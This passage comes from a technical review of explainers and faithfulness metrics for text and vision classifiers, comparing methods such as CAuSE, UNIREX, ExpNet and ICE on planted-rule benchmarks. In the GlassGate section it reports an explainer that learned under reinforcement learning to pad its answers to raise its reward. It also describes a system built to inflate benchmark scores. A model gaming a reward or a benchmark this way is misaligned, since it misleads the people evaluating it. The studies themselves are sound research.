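| FLAVA, questions about images | 41.5 | 29.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen-VL, hateful memes | 55.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen-VL, image and sentence | 77.9 | 69.6 | 80.8 |
| Qwen-VL, questions about images | 18.3 | 8.3 | 28.7 |

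The full loss did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, which is decent evidence that the added terms help the explainer track the classifier's label. On unaltered inputs, it gave the best agreement in 8 of the 12. General vision-language models fine-tuned to imitate the classifier did worse on two datasets but reached 94% on questions about images, above CAuSE's 61% to 88%.

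None of these scores depends on the reason given after "because". In one example, a classifier predicted that an image supported the statement "A juggler is performing outdoors", and CAuSE explained that several people were standing in front of a building. This explanation counts as faithful because its label matches the classifier's prediction, even though the reason never mentions juggling.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested the reasons less directly. They gave a multimodal language model the words and image regions that LIME considered important, and asked it to rank explanations from the three versions of the loss. Explanations from the full loss ranked best on all three datasets, with average scores of 1.01 to 1.15, where 1 is the average across the versions. The lead is small, and it depends on both LIME and the language model being right about the classifier.

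### What the CAuSE theorem proves

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that if $C_2$ is identical to $C_1$, the whole explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier. The proof relies on a lemma that everything between *c* and $C_2$, including GPT-2, returns *c* unchanged. They prove the lemma only for a simplified case where *c* has two numbers, and they assume that the encoder never gives two inputs the same vector.

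Even the simplified lemma has a counterexample. Suppose both heads choose between two classes based on the sum of the two numbers. If the language component always subtracts 0.5 from the first number and adds 0.5 to the second, it leaves the sum unchanged for every input, including when either number is swapped between inputs. The two heads then agree under every swap, although the component has changed *c*.

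A larger problem is that $C_2$ receives a summary of GPT-2's scores for the whole vocabulary, not the words that a user reads. Small differences in the scores of the thousands of words that GPT-2 doesn't output could carry all the information in *c*, so $C_2$ could match $C_1$ perfectly even if GPT-2 wrote the same sentence for every image. This resembles encoding, except that the signal is hidden in the scores rather than in the positions of kept tokens. The theorem therefore wouldn't show that the sentences are true even if all its assumptions held.

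### What a reader can check

Suppose that each kind of explainer describes the Marlowe review. The last column counts the runs of *f* needed for an exact check, including one on the full sentence:

| Output | Example | How to check it | Runs of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of importance | "Marlowe": 0.94 | Remove each word in turn | 9 |
| Shapley value | "Marlowe": 0.40 | Try every subset of words | 256 |
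| Predicted effect | Without "Marlowe", the label becomes negative | Remove "Marlowe" | 2 |
| Sentence | Positive because the acting is superb | Choose a change that would test the reason | Depends on the change |

A predicted effect is the easiest to check, but the user has to suspect "Marlowe" before asking about it, whereas scores point to the name without being asked. An explainer that predicts effects could still help with a search by screening thousands of possible deletions, and the user could then run *f* on the promising ones to confirm them. Li and colleagues recommend always validating such predictions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

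Sentences can describe things that no single token or image region contains. When a classifier answered "yes" to whether a photograph showed a storm, CAuSE gave the reason "because it is black and white". Running the classifier on a colour version would test this. The reason given for the Marlowe review is harder to test. Removing "superb" leaves the positive probability at 0.87, which seems to refute the explanation, but someone could reply that the explanation was about good acting in general, which the name "Marlowe" also suggests.

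## Tests where the right rationale is known

An explainer trained on a sufficiency loss tends to do well on a sufficiency score because both make the same comparison, so a good score is weak evidence that its rationales are faithful. Researchers can run a more independent test by building a model whose reasons they know and checking whether an explainer recovers them. De Cao and colleagues' counting task was a small test of this kind, and Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data for REAL-X served a similar purpose. More recent tests use larger models or, in one case, a complete list of the minimal sufficient reasons for every decision.

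### High scores without better explanations

Zhou and Shah (2022) argue in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that if the ERASER scores measured the quality of an explanation, LIME and SHAP would be unnecessary, because a program could search for the explanation with the best score. They wrote a program that ranks the words of a sentence by importance, filling one position at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings. They tested it on a classifier of film-review sentences and subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get a single score, where higher is better. The search scored 0.72, compared with 0.65 for LIME, 0.58 for SHAP and 0.01 for random rankings. It was also slightly faster than LIME.

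Zhou and Shah recommend the search, partly because it also did fairly well on other scores. But those scores also measure how the classifier responds to missing words, so they provide little independent evidence.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the scores without changing the explanations. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input is a complete text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed. Their system returns the classifier's usual output for complete texts and whatever output gives the best score for the other two. On film reviews, randomly chosen rationales then had a combined score of 0.77, while LIME's rationales for the unaltered classifier had 0.37. An ordinary frozen classifier has no such detector, but the scores of its rationales also depend on how it handles partial texts.

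### Shortcuts planted in a text classifier

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to rely on tokens chosen in advance. They took texts from an existing dataset, inserted invented tokens at random positions, and let those tokens alone determine the label. They then mixed these examples into the original training data. Classifiers trained on this mixture labelled at least 99.7% of new examples of this kind correctly, while classifiers trained only on the original data got the 50% expected by chance. The inserted tokens must therefore have produced the correct labels.

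The test data contained three kinds of planted shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the "token in context" version, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, with 1 being perfect, for film reviews averaging about 200 tokens. "Gradient size" measures how strongly a small change to a token's embedding would affect the output. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence.

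| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

All three methods find the shortcut when it is a single token, so that test can't be used to rank them. On the harder shortcuts, gradient size is the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Results also depend on the baseline. Integrated gradients found BERT's single token only 59% of the time when the baseline was zero vectors instead of mask symbols. A good result on one planted rule is weak evidence about other rules or other networks.

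Zhou and Shah ran a similar test on a search that optimises the ERASER scores. They randomised the labels of film-review sentences, then inserted a sentence that revealed the label, such as "I like this movie." When only positive examples had an inserted sentence, the search found 92% of the inserted words and gradient size found 77%. When negative examples had their own inserted sentences, the search found 67% and gradient size 70%, although gradient size had a combined ERASER score of only 0.22, the lowest of any method except random ranking. Zhou and Shah's explanation for the search's worse result is that deleting words from a text of one class no longer produces a text of the other, so the scores are a poorer guide to the planted rule. Explainers trained with losses based on deletion may have the same weakness.

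Losses and scores based on probabilities can also understate repeated evidence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studied language models that return probabilities for a list of allowed answers without writing any text. These probabilities are often close to 1. In one illustration, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds of an answer from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In a note about a stroke patient, removing any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01. Ranking words by these changes put "minutes" first and "glasses" third, although the patient's reading glasses had nothing to do with the emergency.

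Delaunay put a code word such as "velvet" into routine medical notes and told the models to treat notes containing it as emergencies. Some rules applied when either of two words appeared, and others only when both did. Computing SHAP scores from log-odds instead of probabilities recovered the "either" rules more reliably when probabilities were near 1, but it did worse on the "both" rules. Because the rules were given as instructions and not learned in training, the right rationale is known only if the model followed them, so Delaunay also measured how often each model did.

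### An access policy with a complete answer key

These tests all check whether a method finds the planted tokens, but a faithful rationale should also leave out tokens that had no effect. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that measures both exactly. The fixed model is a small program called GlassGate, which decides whether an AI agent may take an action such as sending an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the content includes credentials such as passwords. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can try them all and list every minimal sufficient reason for every decision.

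GlassGate applies eight blocking rules in order and allows any request that none of them blocks. One rule blocks a request if it contains credentials, goes to a public or unknown site, and uses a tool that sends data out. In an example from the paper, an agent tries to email credentials to a public site. The only minimal sufficient reason for blocking the request is the combination of the tool, the destination and the credentials. The content also includes personal data, the user hasn't logged in, the stated intent is destructive, and there are two earlier violations, but these are distractors, which look suspicious without being part of the reason. Blocked requests have an average of 3.55 distractors.

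Reasons for blocking contain two or three features, because one rule is enough to block a request. Reasons for allowing a request contain three to six, because they have to rule out all eight blocking rules. About half of requests have more than one minimal sufficient reason, and an answer counts as exact if it matches any of them.

The explainer is a language model that is given the request and the decision but not the rules. It has 30 turns to investigate. In each turn it can either submit an altered request and receive the decision (a probe) or ask whether a set of features is sufficient (a check). This makes its task easier than that of an explainer that has to output a mask in one pass.

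When checks are available, the deletion procedure described earlier always finds an exact reason, using one check for each of the ten features. In the email example, it keeps the tool because the set is insufficient without it, and removes the user's role because leaving it out makes no difference.

Arunkumar and colleagues first tested existing models on 120 requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an exact reason for 58% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for 16%. Their usual mistake was citing too many features. Instructing them to remove any feature the decision didn't need raised these rates to 75% and 43%. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at about 50% because on 55 requests it repeatedly replied in the wrong format, which counted as an empty answer. When it did answer, it was exact more than 90% of the time.

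They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate recorded investigations. Some recordings came from the deletion procedure and others from Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and all of them ended in an exact answer. The table gives results on 64 requests, with the added instruction for every language model:

| Explainer | Exact | Sufficient | Checks | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion procedure | 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 0 |
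| Qwen3-4B, 2,000 deletion recordings | 92% | 98% | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 148 deletion recordings | 69% | 100% | 10.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 148 Claude recordings | 53% | 78% | 25.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0% | 25% | 21.8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 91% | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Changing one feature at a time | 52% | 52% | 0 | 28.0 |

Training on recordings of the deletion procedure worked better than training on Claude recordings. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison at 148 recordings with three random seeds, and the worst result with deletion recordings (69%) was above the best with Claude recordings (53%). The model trained on Claude recordings did no better than a simple heuristic that changes each feature and cites those that flip the decision. The best student's lead over Haiku is too small to be reliable with 64 requests. That student also uses as many checks as the deletion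 procedure it imitates and makes more mistakes, so the experiment is useful for studying what training teaches but not as a way to replace the procedure.

### Sufficient answers on new policies, with extra features

The best student did much worse on three public policies it had not trained on, which had three, seven and ten features. Its answers were still sufficient 94% of the time, but only 48% were exact. On average, they had 1.4 more features than the smallest reason. Haiku gave an exact reason in all 47 of the cases it shared with the students, so the new policies weren't too hard. A researcher who measured only sufficiency would have concluded that the student transferred almost perfectly.

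The student had learned a routine fitted to GlassGate. It made ten checks even on the policy with three features, where three were enough. Transfer was also poor in the other direction. A student taught by deletion on five public policies was exact on 92% of requests under those policies but only 28% under GlassGate.

GlassGate's inputs are also much simpler than text. Each feature has only a few possible values, so a sufficiency check can hold the selected features fixed and try every combination of the others. This is impractical for a neural classifier reading a 200-word review, so explainers for text have to learn from much weaker evidence about sufficiency than these students had.

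### A reward that led to padding

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, starting from the student taught by Claude. The answer key made every reward exact, so any bad behaviour had to come from something other than errors in judging the answers. For an explainer that answers in time, their first reward was

$$r_1 = 0.15 + 0.25\,\text{recall} + 0.15\,\text{precision} + 0.25\,\text{sufficient} + 0.20\,\text{exact} - 0.01\,\text{probes}$$

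Recall is the share of relevant features that the answer cites, and precision is the share of cited features that are relevant. "Sufficient" and "exact" are each 1 or 0. After 25 training steps, the average reward had risen by 0.012, but the number of exact answers to 24 requests had fallen from 14 (58%) to 8 (33%), and the average number of surplus features per answer had risen from 0.5 to 2.0.

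The corrected reward gives exact answers half of the total and charges for each surplus feature:

$$r_3 = 0.10 + 0.10\,\text{recall} + 0.15\,\text{precision} + 0.15\,\text{sufficient} + 0.50\,\text{exact} - 0.05\,\text{surplus} - 0.005\,\text{probes}$$

An example shows the difference. Suppose that a decision has one minimal sufficient reason, with three features, and that the explainer makes no probes:

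| Answer | First reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The three features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The three and one irrelevant feature | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Only two of the three | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Both rewards are highest for the exact answer. But leaving out a necessary feature lowers the first reward by 0.53, while adding an irrelevant one lowers it by only 0.24, so an explainer usually gets a higher expected reward by including a feature that may be irrelevant. The corrected reward falls by about the same amount for either mistake. Developers who choose the size penalty for a sufficiency loss face the same trade-off, and they usually don't have a known correct rationale to check for irrelevant features.

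The corrected reward stopped the padding in one run without making the explainer reliably better. Exact answers rose from 63% to 83% on the 24 requests used to monitor training, but only from 53% to 56% on the 64 held-out requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explainer also stopped probing and used all 30 turns for checks, three times as many as the deletion procedure needs. In a second run, with the same reward and a separately trained copy of the student, exact answers fell to 6%. An error-free reward therefore doesn't guarantee success, though two short runs with one small model aren't enough to show that reinforcement learning fails at this task.

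### Decision rules planted in language models

GlassGate's rules are written in ordinary code, so an explainer for it never has to explain a neural network. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to follow rules, each copy with its own randomly generated decision tree. Each model reads ten fields describing, for example, a used car, and answers yes or no. Each tree uses one to four of the fields, as in "yes if the car is new and costs less than $50,000". Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of new inputs.

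They also controlled the explanations the models learned to give. A third learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third a false rule based on other fields, and a third learned no explanations. This matters because an interpretability tool can seem useful even when asking the model would work just as well.

To compare methods, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten inputs with the model's answers, along with the output of one method, and asked it to write down the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The first three columns of numbers show how often its answers matched the model's. The last shows how well the written rule identified the right fields, for models without explanations:

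| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Gradient size | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
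| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

Gradient size and RelP (relevance patching, which modifies how the gradient passes back through the network) were the only methods based on the model's internals that consistently helped. Both score the input tokens, while the other three methods describe what the internal states represent. The logit lens translates these states into likely next words, sparse autoencoders break them into features with short labels, and circuit tracing follows how such features influence each other.

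To find out why the methods differed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several methods gave each field. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% for gradient size, and at most about 2% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder features. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, so "brand" might score highly whether or not the model used it.

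The results are encouraging for token attribution, but they also show how little a list of relevant tokens can tell people. RelP improved scores for identifying fields by about 17 points, but scores for predicting answers by only 5. With four fields in the rule, it raised the field score from 34% to 57%, but predictions were right only 61% of the time, compared with 57% without it. Knowing that a model uses the price doesn't reveal the price at which its answer changes, and even a perfectly faithful rationale for a single prediction would have this limitation.

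Even the gain in prediction is modest. A program built with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree used nothing from inside the model. It took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples, and predicted 77.1% of answers for models without explanations and 78.5% for those with false ones. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. After 78 experiments, it had gained one or two points over RelP.

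*Pando* didn't include trained explainers, LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. Its answer key also lists every field in the whole rule, though a particular prediction may not depend on all of them. If a decision tree answers "yes" for a new car whatever its price, price isn't part of the reason for that answer. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method helps recover a model's general rule, which is related to but different from finding the right rationale for each input.

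### Testing the faithfulness metrics

Known rationales can also test the metrics researchers use when the right rationale is unknown. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this for written explanations, using two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version has been told that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version but not the second. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher, which random scores would do half the time.

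The tests covered seven metrics, using Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. No metric picked the faithful explanation more than 50% of the time for both models on every task. The most reliable metric paraphrases the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It was significantly better than chance in five of eight tests, with results between 51% and 61%. Other metrics depended heavily on the model. For example, one that replaces the reasoning with dots picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen on fact-checking, but 28% for Gemma.

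Two metrics that give only coarse scores, such as pass or fail, ranked the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one less than 8% of the time. Much of this comes from ties, which count as failures and are common with coarse scores. Some of the other failures may come from the altered models. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more likely under each model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, so the analogy results are weak evidence about the metrics.

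Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-evaluation by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva as showing that common tests of written explanations don't measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that the "true" labels in such evaluations also depend on the task and on how researchers alter the model. It recommends putting less effort into finding a universal score and more into working out what each metric measures and where it fails.

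These results don't carry over directly to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which score selected tokens. Zaman and Srivastava adapted their method from an earlier test of metrics for token scores, but that test used random scores as the unfaithful explanations, so a metric can pass just by scoring a sensible explanation above noise. A harder version would use two classifiers that both label the Marlowe sentence positive, one trained to rely on "Marlowe" and the other on "superb". To pass, a metric would have to score "Marlowe" higher as the explanation for the first classifier and "superb" higher for the second. Researchers could build such pairs by planting shortcuts, as Bastings and colleagues did.

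## Comparisons with post-hoc attribution on real models

Planted rules show whether a method can find a known answer, but the classifiers people want explained have no known answer. Researchers mostly compare methods on these classifiers using scores such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Published comparisons disagree about whether trained explainers or post-hoc attribution works better. They also differ in whether the classifier stayed fixed, and some of the scores they report don't measure faithfulness.

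### L2X against LIME, SHAP and gradients

In 2018, Chen and colleagues compared L2X with LIME, SHAP, two gradient methods and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a reference input back through the network. They generated four datasets in which each input was a short list of random numbers. A formula using some of those numbers set the probability of each label. They trained a network on each dataset, kept it fixed, and had every method rank the numbers by importance. Because they had written the formulas, they knew which numbers should rank highest.

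L2X gave the best rankings on two datasets. On a third, where the label depended on the product of two numbers, it tied with SHAP and DeepLIFT, and on the fourth every method was nearly perfect. These results depend on the assumption that the networks used the same numbers as the label formulas, which Chen and colleagues inferred from the networks' error rates.

Their measure, the median rank of the relevant numbers, can also fail to show that a method has missed one of them. In one of the datasets where L2X did best, one number acts as a switch that determines which four others set the label, so five numbers are relevant. A perfect ranking puts them in places one to five, with a median of 3. A method that puts the four in places one to four and the switch last also has a median of 3. Jethani and colleagues later found that L2X and similar explainers often leave out the switch on data like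 this.

Chen and colleagues tested only L2X on real film reviews. They ran the classifier on the ten selected words and also showed those words to people, who guessed the classifier's label correctly for 84.4% of reviews. People who read the full reviews matched it 83.3% of the time. Without results for LIME's or SHAP's ten best words, we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

### UNIREX: training the classifier to fit its explanations

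Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, turned the two ERASER scores into losses. With $t$ for the true label, CE for cross-entropy and $m$ for a margin, the losses are

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \max\big(-m,\; \mathrm{CE}(f(x_R), t) - \mathrm{CE}(f(x), t)\big) + m$$

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m,\; \mathrm{CE}(f(x), t) - \mathrm{CE}(f(x_{\setminus R}), t)\big) + m$$

The margin limits how large a difference the faithfulness losses reward. These losses mainly train the classifier, because UNIREX keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and this hard choice blocks the gradient to the explainer. Training therefore changes the classifier until it responds to the tokens the explainer picked, while the explainer learns from human-marked rationales which tokens to pick. In one version the two networks share an encoder, so the faithfulness losses also affect the explainer indirectly.

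The classifier is therefore not fixed, and the comparison with integrated gradients involves different classifiers. The table gives results on film-review sentences, averaged over rationales of 1% to 50% of the tokens. Times are relative to the faster version of UNIREX:

| Method | Classifier | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | ordinary | 0.119 | 0.258 | 9 |
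| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | ordinary | 0.265 | 0.199 | 112 |
| Integrated gradients, 1,000 steps | ordinary | 0.278 | 0.195 | 2,209 |
| Random scores | trained to fit them | 0.171 | 0.327 | |
| UNIREX, separate networks | trained to fit them | 0.319 | 0.167 | 1 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | trained to fit them | 0.302 | 0.113 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues used three steps in their main comparison to keep the methods' computation similar. UNIREX's best lead in comprehensiveness shrinks from 0.200 to 0.054 with 50 steps, the usual default, and to 0.041 with 1,000 steps, well within the ±0.090 reported for UNIREX. Its lead in sufficiency holds up better.

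The random scores serve as a control because they carry no information about the classifier. Even so, they had higher comprehensiveness than three-step integrated gradients did on the ordinary classifier. The extra training probably made the classifier more sensitive to missing tokens of any kind, which would also explain its worse sufficiency.

One of the baselines, L2E, did keep the classifier fixed. It trains a language model to predict integrated gradients scores in a single pass. On the same sentences its comprehensiveness was 0.012 and its sufficiency 0.009, and the other four datasets showed the same pattern. If these figures are right, the classifier's output hardly changed when L2E's tokens were removed, or when all the other tokens were. That is hard to reconcile with the results for integrated gradients on the same classifier, especially since some rationales contained only 1%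 of the tokens.

Chan and colleagues' combined faithfulness score still places L2E above integrated gradients on four of five datasets. The score averages rescaled sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so excellent sufficiency can make up for very poor comprehensiveness. These figures don't establish whether a trained imitation of integrated gradients is as faithful as the original.

### Searching for the best score

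Hase and colleagues compared explanation methods on fixed BERT classifiers and controlled computation more carefully, allowing each method up to 1,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier per explanation. They removed tokens by blocking attention to them. Their strongest method, parallel local search, runs ten searches at once. Each search starts from a random set of tokens, swaps kept tokens for removed ones, and accepts a new set only if the score improves. A simpler baseline, random search, tries random sets and returns the best one.

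The table gives sufficiency, then comprehensiveness, in percentage points for ordinary classifiers. Apart from SNLI, each dataset pairs a document with a question or claim:

| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 / 82.2 | 43.8 / 34.0 | −1.5 / 87.4 | −1.7 / 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 / 52.0 | 20.8 / 16.8 | −0.6 / 55.8 | −1.2 / 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 / 47.6 | 1.2 / 26.5 | −17.1 / 42.8 | −20.8 / 56.3 |
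| FEVER | −0.2 / 33.9 | 9.7 / 17.8 | −1.5 / 32.5 | −2.0 / 37.7 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 / 39.8 | 13.2 / 15.5 | −7.4 / 35.3 | −10.2 / 40.0 |

Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in every dataset and on comprehensiveness in two. Local search did best on both metrics in every dataset, though its lead over LIME on MultiRC's comprehensiveness was negligible. On very short film-review sentences, where the researchers could try every possible rationale, local search matched the best possible sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best possible comprehensiveness. LIME was about 3 to 4 points worse on both.

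Hase and colleagues also tried a trained explainer but dropped it after early experiments. They report that it did far worse than the other methods that score tokens and, in the supplement, far worse than gradient search, which adjusts a mask for one input at a time. They suggest that a single mapping from inputs to good explanations may be hard to learn for a whole dataset. Gradient search lost to random search on both scores in all five datasets above, so the trained explainer must have scored very poorly.

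This result is a warning, but it is weak evidence about trained explainers in general, because they published no figures for it. Explainers can also fail because of how they are trained. DiffMask, for example, converged only when it started by keeping nearly every token. Brinner and Zarrieß later got the opposite result. On the same classifier, their trained network scored much higher on comprehensiveness than a separate search for each text.

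Still, a one-pass explainer is at a disadvantage on these scores. A search runs *f* on many candidates and keeps the best, while the explainer outputs a single candidate without testing it. A search could start from the explainer's ranking, but the ranking would need to be good to justify the computation spent on it. Hase and colleagues tried something similar with LIME, spending 250 passes on its scores and 750 on searching in the order of those scores. The results were close to those of random search, and 4 points worse on BoolQ's comprehensiveness.

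Scoring worse than search on sufficiency doesn't make an explainer less faithful. In De Cao and colleagues' counting task, exact search kept fewer digits than the trained explainer, but its selections described the network less accurately. A search with a larger budget can find more of these misleading selections, which will improve its sufficiency scores.

### What each explanation costs

The best argument for trained explainers is speed. Hase and colleagues timed their methods on Evidence Inference, whose documents average over 480 words, using one graphics card. These are times for 500 explanations at a single rationale size:

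| Method | Total time | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 2.5 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| LIME | 2.5 hours | 18 seconds |
| Parallel local search | 5 hours | 36 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | 11 hours | 79 seconds |

A trained explainer about the size of BERT should take no longer than computing a single gradient, since it needs only a forward pass. Whether it saves time overall depends on how many explanations the user wants. If developers train an explainer on 7,000 sentences for ten epochs, and each sentence takes a forward and a backward pass through both the explainer and an equally large *f*, training takes 280,000 passes, as many as 280 searches of 1,000 passes each. Searching would be faster for a bank reviewing twenty disputed decisions, but a platform explaining every moderation decision would soon save more time than the training took. Chen and colleagues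 found that L2X took less time than LIME or SHAP for 10,000 explanations, even with its training included.

Search can also work with fewer passes. In the supplement's results with 250 passes per rationale size instead of 1,000, the search methods were better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and worse in 8. LIME did best on comprehensiveness, and one set of its scores gives rationales of every size, whereas a search has to be rerun for each size.

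### Training and testing on the same score

Tests of UNIREX's individual losses show how little success on one score can reveal about another. Chan and colleagues trained the version with a shared encoder on comprehensiveness alone, on sufficiency alone and on both:

| Faithfulness losses used in training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.350 | 0.310 |
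| Sufficiency only | 0.166 | 0.152 |
| Both | 0.302 | 0.113 |

The version trained on sufficiency alone beats 1,000-step integrated gradients on sufficiency (0.152 against 0.195) but does much worse on comprehensiveness (0.166 against 0.278). Which method looks better therefore depends on which score a paper reports, and reporting only the score used in training would favor the trained version.

In an extreme case of the same problem, Hsia and colleagues' random rationales outscored LIME's once the classifier could recognise partial texts. A milder version can occur with a frozen classifier if training and testing use the same replacement rule, because any quirk the explainer learned to exploit in training then also raises its test score.

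Training an explainer on more faithfulness metrics leaves fewer for testing it independently. Shanklin and colleagues cite DeepFaith, a framework that combines ten such metrics to train an explainer. Good results on those ten would mainly show that the training worked. A more informative test would change the input in a way the explainer never encountered in training.

### ExpNet measures agreement with people

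Mihaila (2026), in another paper titled *Learning to Explain*, trained an explainer called ExpNet for frozen BERT classifiers. ExpNet is a network with 417 parameters that gives each token an importance score. Its inputs are 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, which are the weights from BERT's starting marker to the token and from the token to the marker in each of 12 attention heads.

ExpNet learns from rationales that other annotators marked. People marked those for hate speech, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, marked most of those for film reviews and for CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Neither training nor testing runs BERT with tokens missing. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third, measuring overlap with human annotations (F1, where 1 is perfect):

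| Method | Film reviews | CoLA | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 attribution methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Random tokens | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

Mihaila argues that agreement with people is the more principled test, since deleting tokens creates unnatural inputs and nobody knows the true explanation. But a high score on any comparison with human marks, including this one, shows plausibility rather than faithfulness. The test also excludes every input that BERT misclassified, although wrong predictions are often the ones people most want explained.

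Even as a test of plausibility, the comparison may favour ExpNet, because it set the number of tokens to keep for each sentence, while the attribution methods kept a fixed number, which was 15 for CoLA. Many CoLA sentences are so short that 15 tokens is almost the whole sentence, which may be why random tokens beat all 12 methods. On AUROC, which depends only on the ranking of tokens, ExpNet was best on film reviews, but some gradient methods were slightly better on the other two tasks.

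### ICE: beating random tokens

A comprehensiveness of 0.28 means little unless one knows what random tokens would score. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty compare each rationale with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens from the same input. For every set, they measure how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{f_c(x_R) - f_c(\varnothing)}{f_c(x) - f_c(\varnothing)}$$

Here $f_c(\varnothing)$ is the output on an empty input. The rationale's win rate is the share of random sets that retain less than it does, so chance would give 50%. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive probability of 0.78, and gives 0.72 to "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone. With 0.50 for an empty input, the two words retain 0.22/0.28, or 79%. They retain more than 46 of 50 random pairs do, a win rate of 92%. But when words from other texts replace the removed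 words, the same pair's win rate is only 44%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models and four English tasks, using the top 20% of tokens. When tokens were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Nine of the 18 were within five points of 50%, so some may not differ from chance.

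The replacement rule could also change which method looked better. On e-SNLI, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, attention had a slightly higher win rate than gradients under deletion (86.4% against 83.7%), but a much lower one when words from other examples filled the gaps (42.6% against 83.4%). For the same model on long film reviews, attention's win rate rose from 71.3% under deletion to 91.8% with the gaps filled, so neither rule is always stricter. Results also varied with the wording of the prompt. On e-SNLI, gradients' win rate for GPT-2 ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across different wordings.

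They also tested LIME and integrated gradients on BERT. LIME's rationales retained the most on film-review sentences (0.62, against 0.39 for integrated gradients) but only 0.18 on full reviews, where integrated gradients retained 0.52. On three of the five datasets, no method beat random tokens by a statistically significant margin on a single input.

However, the significance test is stricter than that result suggests. With the 100 random sets used for BERT, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the correction for testing 500 inputs at once, no input can count as significant unless about 50 reach that minimum. The result could therefore be 0% even if the rationales beat every random set on almost a tenth of the inputs.

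The study includes no trained explainers, but the same procedure would work for them because it needs only a set of tokens and a model to run.

### When faithfulness criteria disagree

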